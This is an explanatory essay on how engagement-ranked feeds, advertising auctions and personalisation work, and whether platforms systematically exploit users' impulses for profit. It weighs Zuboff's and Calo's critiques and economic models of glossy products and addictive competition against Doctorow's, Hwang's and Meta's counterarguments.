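# Do automated, personalised platforms steer users' impulses toward profit?

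## How platforms choose what users see, and what the claim says

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each item in a large collection and ranks the items accordingly. These systems order the posts on Facebook, Instagram and X, choose the next video on YouTube and TikTok, and suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Companies do not disclose many of the details, but their publications, leaked documents and, in X's case, released code show most of the general design.

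The ranking runs automatically and relies on personalisation, which means using data about a person to fit content, advertisements, prices or timing to them. The company that sets the ranking's goals usually earns more when people watch, click or buy. Critics conclude that automation and personalisation, used in pursuit of profit, systematically direct users' impulses toward revenue. Whether this steering claim holds depends a good deal on how the company earns its money and what the software maximises.

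### Where the money comes from

Advertising pays for most social media. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026, including $63.06 billion from advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta sells the chance to put an advertisement in front of a particular user. It can earn more by showing more advertisements or by charging more for each. In that quarter it did both, as the number shown rose 10% and the average price rose 14%. Meta can show more advertisements when users spend more time in the app, and each one is worth more to the advertiser when Meta can better predict who will respond.

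According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, companies therefore tune their feeds to lengthen sessions, increase interaction and bring users back more times a day. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert group on recommender systems, points out that longer use also helps companies target later advertisements, because users who stay longer leave more data behind.

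Subscribers, by contrast, pay a fixed fee, so an extra hour of viewing doesn't directly bring in more money. Their behaviour matters to the company mainly because people who rarely use a service tend to cancel it. Subscriptions are a small part of Meta's business. In the third quarter of 2025, its apps earned $50.08 billion from advertisements and $690 million from other sources, mostly paid WhatsApp messaging and subscriptions (PPC Land, *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, 2025).

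A marketplace that charges commission takes a percentage of each sale, so it gains little from browsing that doesn't lead to one. Free mobile games typically use in-app sales, charging for extra lives or virtual goods during play, when a player has just lost and wants to continue. An impulse can therefore be worth money under any of these models, though the impulse differs: to keep scrolling, to buy something unplanned, or to put off cancelling.

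### The loop, step by step

The platform first records what each user does with each item. This includes likes, replies, shares and follows, but also things the user may not think of as expressing anything, such as how many seconds a post stayed on the screen before the user scrolled on. This measured activity, which also includes clicks, watch time, comments and return visits, is called engagement.

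When the user opens the app, the software has to choose a few dozen items from an enormous pool. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describe the usual sequence. Automated filters first remove prohibited material. A fast, rough model then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to around 500 that might interest this user. A larger model, trained on the log, estimates the chance that the user will like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each one.

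X (2026) reports that it no longer uses any hand-written indicators of relevance in this step, and that its model predicts what a user will respond to from the user's past likes, replies and shares.

A formula then combines the predictions into a single score for each item, and the software sorts the items by score. It then adjusts the order, for instance to keep one prolific author from filling the screen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's code, reports that X scores a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows the user 35. The user reacts to those 35 or scrolls past them, the reactions go into the log, and engineers retrain the models on the enlarged log. The models therefore learn partly from behaviour that their own earlier predictions helped to cause. No one at the company has to decide that a given person should see a given post.

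Companies want revenue and users who come back, but their platforms optimise for engagement. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a practical reason. A company can't measure how showing one post to one person affects next year's revenue, but for every post it knows within seconds whether the person clicked. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the company wants, and some critics attribute the whole problem to the gap between the two. Engagement optimisation means automatically choosing content or design to increase this measure.

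### The ranking formula

In its usual form the score is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The chances come from the model and differ for every pairing of user and post. The weights reflect how much the company values each kind of action.

Suppose a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 10. Post A has a 0.20 chance of a like from this user and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Post B has chances of 0.05 and 0.04, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. B ranks higher, even though the user is four times as likely to like A. If a comment's weight were below 5, A would rank higher with the same user and the same predictions. The company builds its goals into the system largely by choosing these weights.

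In the code that X published in August 2026, a reply had a weight of 5, ten times that of a like (0.5), and copying a post's link had a weight of 20, Social Media Today reported. Tapping "not interested" had a weight of −43, muting the author −59 and reporting the post −234. The weights multiply the predicted chance of each action, not the number of past actions, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some readers of the code thought. Reports are so rare that a small weight would barely affect a post's score. A one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report the post subtracts 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds.

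These figures go out of date quickly. By early December 2026, the figure for a like was 0.708 and the figure for "not interested" was −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest release by a user named Mick.

Companies set the weights in different ways. Thorburn and colleagues found that Facebook varies them from user to user, and that Google and LinkedIn have used software to search for the weights that most improve a broader measure, such as how many users keep coming back. They also stress that no real platform ranks on engagement alone, since the formula normally includes penalties for things like low-quality news. Some newer systems have no fixed weights in the final sum. Moehring and colleagues describe designs in which a neural network produces the score directly. The network is trained on past actions to which the company has already assigned values, so the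 company's priorities still influence the score through training.

A weight can favour a kind of content that nobody chose to promote. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes an August 2026 post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, because angry replies also count as replies. X tried to fix this by raising the weight on replies between friends. Bier claimed that this reduced ragebait by a very large amount, but the Engadget reporter doubted it, based on one personal feed.

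Platforms choose advertisements through a separate auction. According to Facebook's guide for advertisers, the platform multiplies each advertiser's bid for a desired result by the predicted chance that the user will produce it, then adds an estimate of the advertisement's value to the user. The highest total wins. If user value is equal, a $2 bid with a 5% chance of success (worth 10 cents) beats a $5 bid with a 1% chance (worth 5 cents).

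### Testing on live users

Companies test changes to this loop with A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on live users. To find out whether comments should have weight 10 or weight 5, a company assigns one random group of users to each setting and compares what the groups do over the following days or weeks. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between large groups is good evidence that the setting caused it.

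Reading the formula cannot replace such a test. When Twitter (now X) first published its formula in 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that this did not mean two to four times the audience, because a score affects reach only through a chain of reactions among users, and only Twitter could measure the outcome.

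A company that runs many tests and keeps the winners will accumulate features that raise its chosen measure, even if nobody there understands why they work. In a two-week trial, a change that raises clicks now but drives users away next year looks like a success. Moehring and colleagues argue that companies reward their product teams for such short-term gains, and they want platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least twelve months so that slower effects can be measured.

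### Impulses and considered preferences

Someone who has resolved to eat better comes home tired and eats a whole bag of crisps. Eating them was an impulse, an urge acted on without reflection, which the person may or may not endorse afterwards. The resolution was a considered preference, which is what a person wants on reflection, as shown by surveys, commitments or choices made in advance. Impulses are not always bad, and the same person might eat the same crisps at a party and be glad of it. The problem arises when an impulse conflicts with a considered preference and somebody else profits from the impulse.

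Moehring and colleagues apply the distinction to the actions a platform logs. Sharing a link without opening it is probably impulsive, as is liking a video after a few seconds. Filling in a survey, saving a post for later or changing one's settings is more likely to be deliberate. They concede that the sorting is rough, since a long comment may be a considered reply or a rant. Because the log records what users did but not their state of mind, high engagement alone is weak evidence either that a platform is steering users' impulses or that it is giving them what they want.

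It still matters which actions a company counts. Narayanan thought it was a good sign that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently ignored how long people look at a post, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. X's August 2026 code does count viewing time, at 0.004 per predicted second, so about two minutes of predicted viewing adds as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

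### Three strengths of the claim

People who argue about steering often defend one version of the claim and attack another. The weakest version is that platforms sometimes exploit impulses. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish this, such as an internal memo, a court's finding about a particular feature, or an experiment in which a design led people into choices they regretted. More cases of the same kind make this version more certain but don't establish a stronger one.

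The middle version holds that platforms' incentives push them toward exploiting impulses as a rule, which is what the word "systematically" adds. On this view, the tendency arises from the objective, the data and competition, and would persist even if a particular manager or abusive feature were removed. The objective counts a click the same way whatever state of mind produced it. The data contain many quick, easy actions and comparatively few deliberate ones. Competition puts a company at risk if it holds back while its rivals do not.

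Showing that platforms tend to steer users' impulses toward profit requires evidence that feeds ranked by engagement contain more content users would disown than feeds ranked in other ways, that this recurs across companies, and that restraint costs companies money. Isolated scandals are not enough. If exploited users left fast enough to make the practice unprofitable, companies would have a financial reason to avoid it.

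The strongest version of the claim is that platforms can control what users do. Accurate prediction does not show this, because a system may predict a click from a recorded habit. Showing control would take experiments in which randomly assigned changes to the feed caused large, lasting shifts in people's behaviour or wishes, in a direction the company chose. The effects may be small, but small effects can still be lucrative. If better ranking raises the chance of a click from 2% to 3%, the company gets 50% more clicks, which is worth a great deal of money across a billion users. Each user makes, on average, only one more click per hundred items shown, which seems too small a change to call "control".

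Critics such as Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term "surveillance capitalism", hold that the pursuit of profit drives platforms to shape behaviour as well as predict it, which makes directing users' impulses part of their business. Sceptics answer that feeds and advertisements influence people less than the companies selling them claim, and that users who feel exploited can leave. Others accept much of the harm but blame the use of engagement as a measure of success. They argue that software which maximises engagement will drift away from what users value, even if nobody intends to manipulate them.

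## The case that profit drives platforms to control impulses

The strongest form of the steering claim is that platforms sell influence over behaviour, and that they watch people and predict what they will do in order to gain that influence. Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, gives the best-known version. Lawyers have described how such influence could target one person at a particular moment, and economists have asked whether ordinary competition would produce the same result without anyone planning it.

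### Zuboff's argument, step by step

In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff describes surveillance capitalism as developing in stages, each of which creates pressure for the next.

1. A platform collects more data about behaviour than it needs to run its service. Google at first used its search logs only to improve the search engine. After the dot-com crash, with investors losing patience, it began using them to match advertisements to users. Zuboff calls the data left over after improving the service "behavioural surplus".
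2. The platform turns this surplus into predictions of what people will do and earns money from businesses that want to bet on them. Users are not the customers in this trade. They supply the raw material. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.
3. Companies compete to predict with greater certainty. They need more data, and then more varied data, so they extend collection from searches to cars, homes and phones, and from there to voices, faces and moods.
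4. Watching people more closely eventually stops being enough, because the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. Companies start to intervene. Zuboff's examples include showing a "buy" button just as a runner finishes a run, and shutting down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late.

At this last stage, she writes, "the goal now is to automate us".

Zuboff's favourite illustration is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real streets to catch virtual creatures. Niantic Labs, which began inside Google, developed it. Restaurants, bars and shops paid to feature in the game, and Zuboff argues that it herded players there to eat, drink and buy. In *'The goal is to automate us'*, an interview with Naughton (2019), she presents the game as an experiment in changing behaviour for commercial ends, alongside Facebook's tests of whether a feed's emotional tone spreads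 to its readers.

This argument does not assume that companies wish their users harm. Zuboff describes their attitude as "radical indifference", because they record what people do without regard for what it means to them. She also argues that users have much less power to stop platforms from mistreating them than customers had over earlier companies. Ford needed workers and car buyers, but a platform's paying customers are other businesses, and its users have come to depend on the service.

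### Which steps hold

The early history is hard to dispute. Google started using its logs to place advertisements, and its revenue soared. But "selling predictions" is a loose description of the business, because advertisers are buying the chance to reach people.

If better predictions bring in more money, companies are under pressure to collect more data. How much each additional kind of data improves predictions is an empirical question, and the improvement could become very small long before a company starts recording heartbeats and tone of voice.

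The move from predicting to shaping has a gap in it. Certainty isn't what earns the money. A user who is certain not to buy is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to an advertiser. A platform gains by raising the chance of a purchase, whether or not this makes the user easier to predict. Zuboff's conclusion about incentives therefore survives, and on simpler grounds than hers: any company that earns more when people respond has a reason to make them respond. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a separate argument that software trained to maximise clicks may learn to make people more predictable.)

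Platforms may have a reason to control users' impulses without being able to, and Zuboff's evidence that they can is thin. She quotes the research director of Gartner, an advisory firm, who expects connected devices to let businesses sell "guaranteed outcomes", and she reasons that nobody could offer such guarantees without "the power to make it so". But companies often promise results that they can't deliver. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her, "You can make people do things with this technology", and added that even moving 5% of people would count. He was describing his own company's product, and the 5% was a supposition. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, object that she infers these companies' power from their ambitions and sales talk.

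Her examples have the same weakness. Shops paid to appear in Pokémon Go, which shows that Niantic found buyers for visits, but not how many of the visitors would have come anyway. Facebook's experiment was a proper test, but it measured the emotional wording of people's posts, not what they bought.

A platform can also change people's behaviour without exploiting them. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, call Zuboff's argument insufficient because a platform that changes what people do may be directing them to better products. A player may be delighted by the long walk the game sends them on. Anyone making the steering claim must therefore explain why the profitable choices would so often be ones that users would reject on reflection.

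### Finding the weak moment

The law professor Ryan Calo offers part of an explanation in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). Marketers have long known that people in general make certain mistakes, such as reading $9.99 as much less than $10. Calo argues that firms that study each customer and personalise every part of the experience can go further and "uncover and even trigger consumer frailty at an individual level". They can also reach the customer at any hour, whereas a shopkeeper has to wait for someone to walk in.

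How well a person resists an impulse varies with the hour and their mood. Most people who have decided to save money can ignore an offer at ten in the morning, but the same offer may work at midnight after a bad day, when their phone is still within reach. An earlier version of *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies have tried to estimate "prime vulnerability moments" at which to advertise beauty products.

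Calo describes a capability that matters much only if a firm can recognise the right moment to act from the data it holds, and if acting then sells noticeably more than acting at a random time. Vladeck, replying in the same law review, accepts Calo's description of how powerful digital marketing is but thinks that some factors may reduce the risks, and that regulators could deal with the worst abuses under their existing powers.

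In *'Hypernudge'* (2016), Karen Yeung, another legal scholar, examines the setting in which people choose. In behavioural economics, a nudge is a change in how options appear that makes people more likely to choose one while leaving the others open, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. Everyone in the canteen sees the same fixed display, but software can rearrange the options for each person after every tap. According to *Hypernudge*, programs find correlations in data that nobody could otherwise observe, and use them to arrange the information around a decision so that it directs people's attention and choices where the "choice architect" prefers.

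A ranked feed fits this description closely. The platform forbids nothing, since the user can still scroll past anything or close the app, but it chooses the options on the screen based on what worked a minute ago. The same technique can serve the user's interests or someone else's. A navigation app uses it to re-route a driver around a traffic jam, and the driver is usually grateful. On both Yeung's and Zuboff's accounts, the technique becomes steering because the architect's preferences may differ from the user's.

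### Exploitation without a villain

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, both Nobel laureates in economics, think markets will routinely produce this conflict. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), they use "phishing" for tricking people into serving the trickster's interests instead of their own, and "phool" for anyone who falls for it, which they think includes everyone. Even so, they call themselves "admirers of the free-market system" (quoted in ProMarket).

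Akerlof and Shiller compare markets to supermarket queues. Shoppers look for the shortest line, so it is rare to find one that is much quicker than the rest. Investors look for unusual profits in the same way, and those profits disappear as people move in to take them. In a passage that Naked Capitalism's *Angling for Dollars* (2015) reproduces, Akerlof and Shiller apply this to human weakness. If a weakness offers more than the normal profit, some business people will notice, and one of them will pursue it. Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that the idea grew out of a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had described psychology as the search for human error and economics as the study of equilibrium, in which someone takes any available profit. Together, these descriptions imply that someone will also take the profit available from human error.

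The argument allows for most sellers being decent, as long as a few are not and the decent ones lose business to them. Online, it may require even less bad intent, because companies can use A/B tests to find what sells. If a game sells the most extra lives by offering them just after a near miss, the company profits from players' frustration without anyone having planned to.

The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that people care how they earn their profits. Many, it argues, prefer a lower return from honest business to a higher one from trickery, so there is no reason to expect every profitable trick to be used. That is a fair objection to the claim that every such trick will be used, but a weaker one to the claim that exploitation will be common, at least where entry is easy, as it is for makers of phone apps. Among a few very large platforms, one owner's scruples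 could make a real difference. But scruples help only when someone knows what the product is doing, and automatic testing can change a product without anyone knowing what it now does.

Akerlof and Shiller have good grounds for saying that competition won't protect people from profitable exploitation, but their argument cannot establish which forms of exploitation are profitable once customers have had time to react. A trick that brings in $5 today but loses a customer worth $50 is unprofitable, so competition gives nobody a reason to try it. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic reply to their book, finds that honest trading can be an advantage under certain circumstances.

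### A model of products that look better than they are

Acemoglu and colleagues ask when exploiting users is profitable. Their model has one platform, one user and several products. Each product is either good, worth 1 to the user, or bad, worth 0. The user can't tell which and learns only by buying. Good products never disappoint, but bad ones eventually do, and the user then stops buying them.

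Some bad products are also "glossy", meaning that their faults stay hidden at first. The paper's examples include Candy Crush and FarmVille, games with attractive graphics that often let new players win early. Credit cards whose costs come later would be another example. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts longer when ρ is low. After that, bad news arrives at a rate γ.

As long as nothing goes wrong, the user grows more confident. If μ is the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good, and λ is the chance that a bad product would still be glossy, then μ rises at the rate

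μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ

The platform always charges μ, the most that the user will pay, so the price rises with the user's confidence.

Before big data arrives, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy, and the platform offers whichever product the user thinks is best. Afterwards, the platform can tell which are glossy from the behaviour of similar users, though it still doesn't know for certain which are good.

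Suppose a user gives each of 100 products a 50% chance of being good. In fact, 50 are good, 25 are bad but glossy, and 25 are bad and not glossy. The platform can tell which 25 are glossy. If it offers one of the other 75, the product has a 67% chance (50 in 75) of being good, and the user gets a bargain because they pay only 0.50 for it at first. If it offers a glossy one, the user pays 0.50 for something worthless.

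Whether the platform earns more by steering the user towards the glossy product or away from it depends on how long the gloss lasts. If the gloss never wears off, the user never finds out that the product is worthless, and its price climbs from 0.50 towards 0.67. The glossy product is then safer to sell than one without gloss, which has a one-in-three chance of being bad, in which case the user will find out and sales will stop. If the gloss wears off quickly, the glossy product will soon disappoint the user, and the platform earns more by steering the user away from it.

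The general results follow the same pattern. When gloss is short-lived enough, the platform's extra knowledge raises its profits and makes the user better off. When gloss lasts long enough, profits still rise, but the user loses more than the platform gains. A bigger catalogue can then make matters worse, because it gives the platform more chances to find a glossy product. The proof of this last result assumes that there are enough products and that the user starts with similar opinions of all of them.

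This model adds a condition that Zuboff's argument lacked. The same data, held by the same profit-seeking company, can help or harm people, depending on how long a bad choice keeps feeling like a good one. The model predicts that a platform would steer people away from impulse purchases they regret the next morning, because the appeal fades quickly. The danger lies in habits and purchases whose costs build up slowly, such as habits that cut into sleep or subscriptions the user has forgotten.

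The model is about mistaken beliefs, however, and people can act on impulse even when their beliefs are correct. Its user stops buying as soon as the truth comes out. It does not cover a person who knows that another hour of videos will ruin the morning and watches anyway. Makhdoumi told Duke's Fuqua School of Business that platforms can predict the mechanisms behind impulse buying and "may use them for gain", but this goes somewhat beyond the model. Acemoglu and colleagues point to separate work by Liu and others (2023) as closer to the problem of impulse. In it, sharing data gives people access to products they want and also lets firms identify and exploit those with poor self-control.

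### A model of platforms that compete for attention

Weak self-control is more central to the economic model in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022). Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. The user sees this choice, decides which platforms to join, and then divides a limited amount of attention among them. The platforms are free and earn money in proportion to the attention they get.

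Ichihashi and Kim use "more addictive" to describe a change to a service that lowers the total benefit a user gets from any given amount of use but raises the benefit of using it a little more. A notification system that interrupts dinner might do this by making life with the app worse while making the app harder to ignore. They suggest that habit could also have this effect, because the more people have used a service in the past, the more they need now to get the same enjoyment.

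To illustrate the results, they use a simple formula. A user who spends attention a on a platform with addictiveness d gets a benefit of

1 − e^−(a − d)

and each unit of attention costs the user 0.5, because there are other things to do. The units are arbitrary. Solving the model for two amounts of available attention, one scarce and one more plentiful, gives these outcomes:

| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness of each | User's net benefit |
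|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

If a user has only 0.5 units of attention to give, a lone platform gets all of it even if its service isn't addictive, so it has nothing to gain by making the service addictive. If a rival enters, each platform can take attention from the other by being slightly more addictive. When both do this, they end up splitting the user's attention equally, and the only lasting effect is that the user is worse off.

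When a user has 1.0 units of time to spend, a platform without rivals can increase use by becoming more addictive, and it does so until going further would stop the user from joining. A rival helps in this case, because a user who finds one service too unpleasant can spend the time on the other.

Whether competition protects users therefore depends on how much more attention they have to give. When users have little time left, platforms can grow only by taking it from one another, and competition makes them more addictive. Adding many more platforms has much the same effect as reducing the time users have available. The zero in the first row depends on the assumption that a platform with nothing to gain from being addictive will choose not to be. Ichihashi and Kim show that this assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost money to build.

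When addictive features are expensive enough, competing platforms make themselves more addictive than is good for their own profits. They would all earn more if they could agree on a limit, but each gains by exceeding it while the others hold back. Platforms overuse attention much as fishing fleets overfish a shared stock, except that people can decline to join. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that incentives generally push companies towards exploitation.

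How addictive a platform makes its service also depends on how it earns money. If it charges a fixed price and earns nothing from attention, it chooses not to make the service addictive at all. Users don't always gain from paying a fixed price, though. When at least two platforms compete, and users have a fixed amount of attention and lose nothing by giving it, they are better off with free, addictive services, because they would pay more for the better ones than the improvement is worth.

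All of this assumes that features that win attention make the service worse. Ichihashi and Kim also solve a version of their model in which people value the features that hold their attention, and in that version competition improves the service. Experiments are needed to determine which version describes autoplay or a feed ranked by engagement.

### What users can foresee

The two models make nearly opposite assumptions about how much users understand. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users see how addictive each service is before joining and know what will happen afterwards. They can't join and then use the service in moderation, so their only defence is to stay away. Platforms in this model can exploit users without fooling them, because a person can foresee the lost evenings, judge that the service is still just worth having, and join.

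Users' foresight also limits how addictive the platforms become, because people who foresee the pull of a service can refuse to join. People who underestimate that pull would sign up anyway, which would weaken this restraint with or without competition between platforms. The model may therefore understate the harm to naive users. It overstates the harm to people who can join and keep their use under control, and Ichihashi and Kim say it is unsuitable for that case.

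Even users with foresight cannot solve the problem on their own. Ichihashi and Kim consider a "digital curfew", a cap on the time people can spend on platforms. Under some conditions, a cap makes competing platforms less addictive because they have less to gain from extending total use. But in the model, platforms respond only to users' collective behaviour, so one person's limit does not change how they design their services. Nobody therefore sets a limit voluntarily, even where everyone would benefit if all users did.

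In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the harm depends on users being fooled. Users reason correctly except that they don't realise the platform knows which products are glossy. Someone who did realise this could treat any unexpected recommendation as a warning. Acemoglu and colleagues note that there is then an equilibrium in which the platform can't use its extra information at all. That would end both the manipulation and the helpful recommendations, since a suspicious user can't tell them apart.

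Acemoglu and colleagues think the blind spot is realistic because most people don't understand what platforms can do with data. They leave open whether it would last as users get used to the new conditions. In the 2023 version, they also left competition between platforms to later work, but in the 2024 version they suggest helping new platforms enter the market if those platforms can credibly promise to treat data differently. Their model has only one platform, so it doesn't directly support that proposal. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a new entrant that makes money from attention can leave users worse off.

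## The case that the power is overstated and users can leave

Some sceptics think platforms can't direct people's impulses nearly as well as Zuboff fears. Others, including the companies, say platforms have no reason to exploit their users because the users would leave. The two arguments are independent, and they fit together awkwardly because the risk of losing users can only restrain a company that has the power to exploit them.

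### Believing the sales pitch

The best-known reply to Zuboff is Doctorow's *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He observes that critics disbelieve almost everything technology companies say about themselves but believe what they tell advertisers. Zuboff also relies on patents, which he thinks prove little because applicants claim as much as they can and may patent things they have never built. He doesn't accept advertisers' spending as proof that the product works either, because investors put huge sums into managed funds that nearly always do worse than funds that track the market.

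Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, calls criticism that relies on hype "criti-hype". Such critics accept a company's boasts about its technology but call it terrifying instead of marvellous. Doctorow has since accused Mark Zuckerberg of "flogging to investors" a "mind-control ray", as Belshaw recounts in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*.

The drugstore data scientist who told Zuboff that his technology could make people do things is the kind of source Vinsel has in mind. The data scientist's boast could still be true, but Vinsel's term is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, or from tests that a company ran for its own use, where fooling itself would cost it money.

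### Finding people and persuading them

Doctorow thinks that most of what looks like mind control is ordinary targeting. People replace a fridge only a few times in their lives, so manufacturers struggle to reach them in the few weeks when they want a new one. Facebook can show the advertisement to people who have just bought a house or complained about a broken fridge, which reaches more likely buyers without changing what anyone wants. The same targeting helps sellers of fraudulent loans find desperate people. He regards this as a serious harm, but as fraud rather than brainwashing.

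Finding receptive buyers isn't always harmless. The data that identify someone whose fridge has broken down could also identify Calo's tired shopper at midnight. In both cases the seller has only found someone at a moment when they are receptive. The cases differ in whether the buyer is still glad of the purchase the next morning.

Doctorow accepts that some techniques bypass people's judgement, such as countdown timers on checkout pages and free games that become impossible at a certain level unless the player pays. But he thinks people get used to them, much as they stop hearing the hum of a refrigerator, and that this happens faster because every company copies whatever works. His example is Zynga, the maker of FarmVille, which lost half its users within two years of its peak. He suggests that the companies' demand for data, which Zuboff takes as a sign of power, may be a sign of weakness,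 because if each trick wears off, a company needs more data to keep the influence it already has.

Platforms' demand for data fits either view of their power, and games lose players for many reasons. Even if each trick wears off, a steady supply of new ones could keep people hooked. Total use has not collapsed. The typical user spends more than two hours a day on social media, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

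Doctorow jokes about mind-control rays, but his account of Facebook also accepts a version of the steering claim, applied to the impulse to keep scrolling. He argues that because people ignore nearly all the advertisements, the company has to keep them on the site long enough to respond to one, and it does this by feeding them arguments that make them miserable. He denies, however, that data lets a company sell anything to anyone.

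### Monopoly as the rival explanation

If persuasion is weak, something else must explain why a few companies have so much influence, and Doctorow argues that monopoly does. Google handled more than 86% of web searches when he wrote, and most people look only at the first few results, so a mistake at the top of the page misleads many people who have no reason to suspect it. He says Facebook treated its users better when it had more competitors, and got markedly worse each time a major one failed.

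He therefore wants regulators to break the companies up, and he doubts that charging users would help. In a monopoly, he writes in Pluralistic's *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), "you're the product irrespective of whether you're paying". In Ichihashi and Kim's model, however, a platform that charges a fixed price instead of selling attention has no reason to be addictive, while more competition can strengthen that incentive for platforms that do sell attention. Breaking up Facebook might improve the treatment of people's data but still leave several smaller companies competing for the same users' time.

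The security expert Bruce Schneier, replying in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), blames both surveillance and monopoly. Doctorow's argument is consistent with that view. A company that people can't easily leave can also exploit them more with less risk of losing them.

### Whether the advertisements work

Tim Hwang, a former Google employee, argues in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that companies often target people using faulty data, that no human sees most online advertisements, and that the ones people do see may not affect sales, according to The Nation's *One Weird Trick for Destroying the Digital Economy*. He compares the market to mortgage lending before the 2008 crash. Advertisers can't tell what they are getting, and the agencies and platforms in between have a strong incentive to keep them spending. AdExchanger's *Is Programmatic a Bubble* summarises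 his forecast that the bubble will eventually burst and advertisers will leave.

A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, found Hwang persuasive as a guide to spending an advertising budget but worried that he was "shouting into the void". Advertisers haven't left, and Meta's advertising revenue was still growing in 2026. That growth doesn't prove that the advertisements work, because buyers who can't measure what they are getting may overpay for years, but it counts against the idea that advertisers were about to find out they were overpaying.

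A better test is to turn targeting off for a random group of users and compare what they buy with what everyone else buys. If Hwang is right, the difference should be small. Even then, the claim that platforms steer users to keep scrolling would still stand, because a platform that sells attention profits from scrolling whether or not the advertisements sell anything. Advertisers who overpay for attention give it more reason to keep people scrolling.

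### Small effects and vulnerable people

Doctorow also argues that behavioural tricks bring in too little to matter, because tripling the rate at which people buy something gains little if the rate stays below 1%. That may be true for the user, but a seller whose sales triple gains a great deal, even if nearly everyone still ignores the advertisement. The sales figures alone don't show how many of the extra buyers would regret their purchase.

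Averages can also hide people who are affected far more than the rest. As Doctorow says, most people who try slot machines play for a while and move on, but a few lose everything, and casinos can make enough from those few to stay in business. He thinks advertising platforms can't, because each user brings in only fractions of a penny at a time. That may hold for a feed full of advertisements, but it is less convincing for a game that sells extra lives, where one player can keep paying all night. Doctorow accepts that companies can manipulate small groups dramatically, which is all the weakest version of the steering claim requires, but he calls such manipulation "a real concern" and not a threat to society as a whole.

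*Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) compares people who felt that they had lost control of their Facebook use and that it was harming their lives with people who didn't. The first group received 27.4% more notifications and responded to a larger share of them, though no faster. The differences were small, at 0.15 and 0.18 standard deviations. People who post and comment more get more replies, so the extra notifications may result from heavy use rather than cause it.

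### The companies' defence

Facebook's most detailed answer to its critics was *You and the Algorithm* (2021), an essay by Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then the company's vice-president for global affairs. Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation* describes the essay as an effort to move the debate onto terms that suited Facebook.

In the full text, which SmartCompany republished, Clegg compares a feed to a dinner for which one partner shops and the other cooks. The user chooses the ingredients by picking friends, pages and groups, and the software makes the meal from them. The average person could see thousands of posts at any time. Without personalisation, he says, using the internet would be like searching Netflix's whole catalogue in alphabetical order.

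Clegg is right that personalisation saves people a lot of searching. But his comparison with shopping is weak because ranking software also learns from behaviour that people may not intend as a choice, such as how long they look at a post. The comparison is weaker still for a feed like TikTok's, which is full of videos from people the user never chose to follow. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objects that Clegg assumes people make rational, informed decisions about what they see.

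Clegg says that the goal of ranking is to show people what they find meaningful, "not to keep you glued to your smartphone for hours on end". His best evidence is a 2018 change that favoured posts from friends and family over posts from media companies and celebrities. By his account, it cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day and reduced the company's market value by billions of dollars. That is about 80 seconds a day for each of the 2.3 billion users Facebook claimed at around that time. So the company did give up some engagement, at least for a while. But if that is why its market value fell, the episode also supports the critics' claim that restraint costs platforms money.

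Clegg also argues that advertisers, who provide most of the revenue, don't want their brands next to hateful posts. Many well-known brands joined a boycott over this in 2020. This gives platforms a good reason to remove hate speech, which Clegg puts at seven or eight views in every 10,000, but no reason to discourage someone from watching a harmless cookery video at one in the morning. Advertisers that depend on repeat custom do want buyers to be happy with their purchases, but sellers who expect to deal with each customer only once can ignore buyers' regrets.

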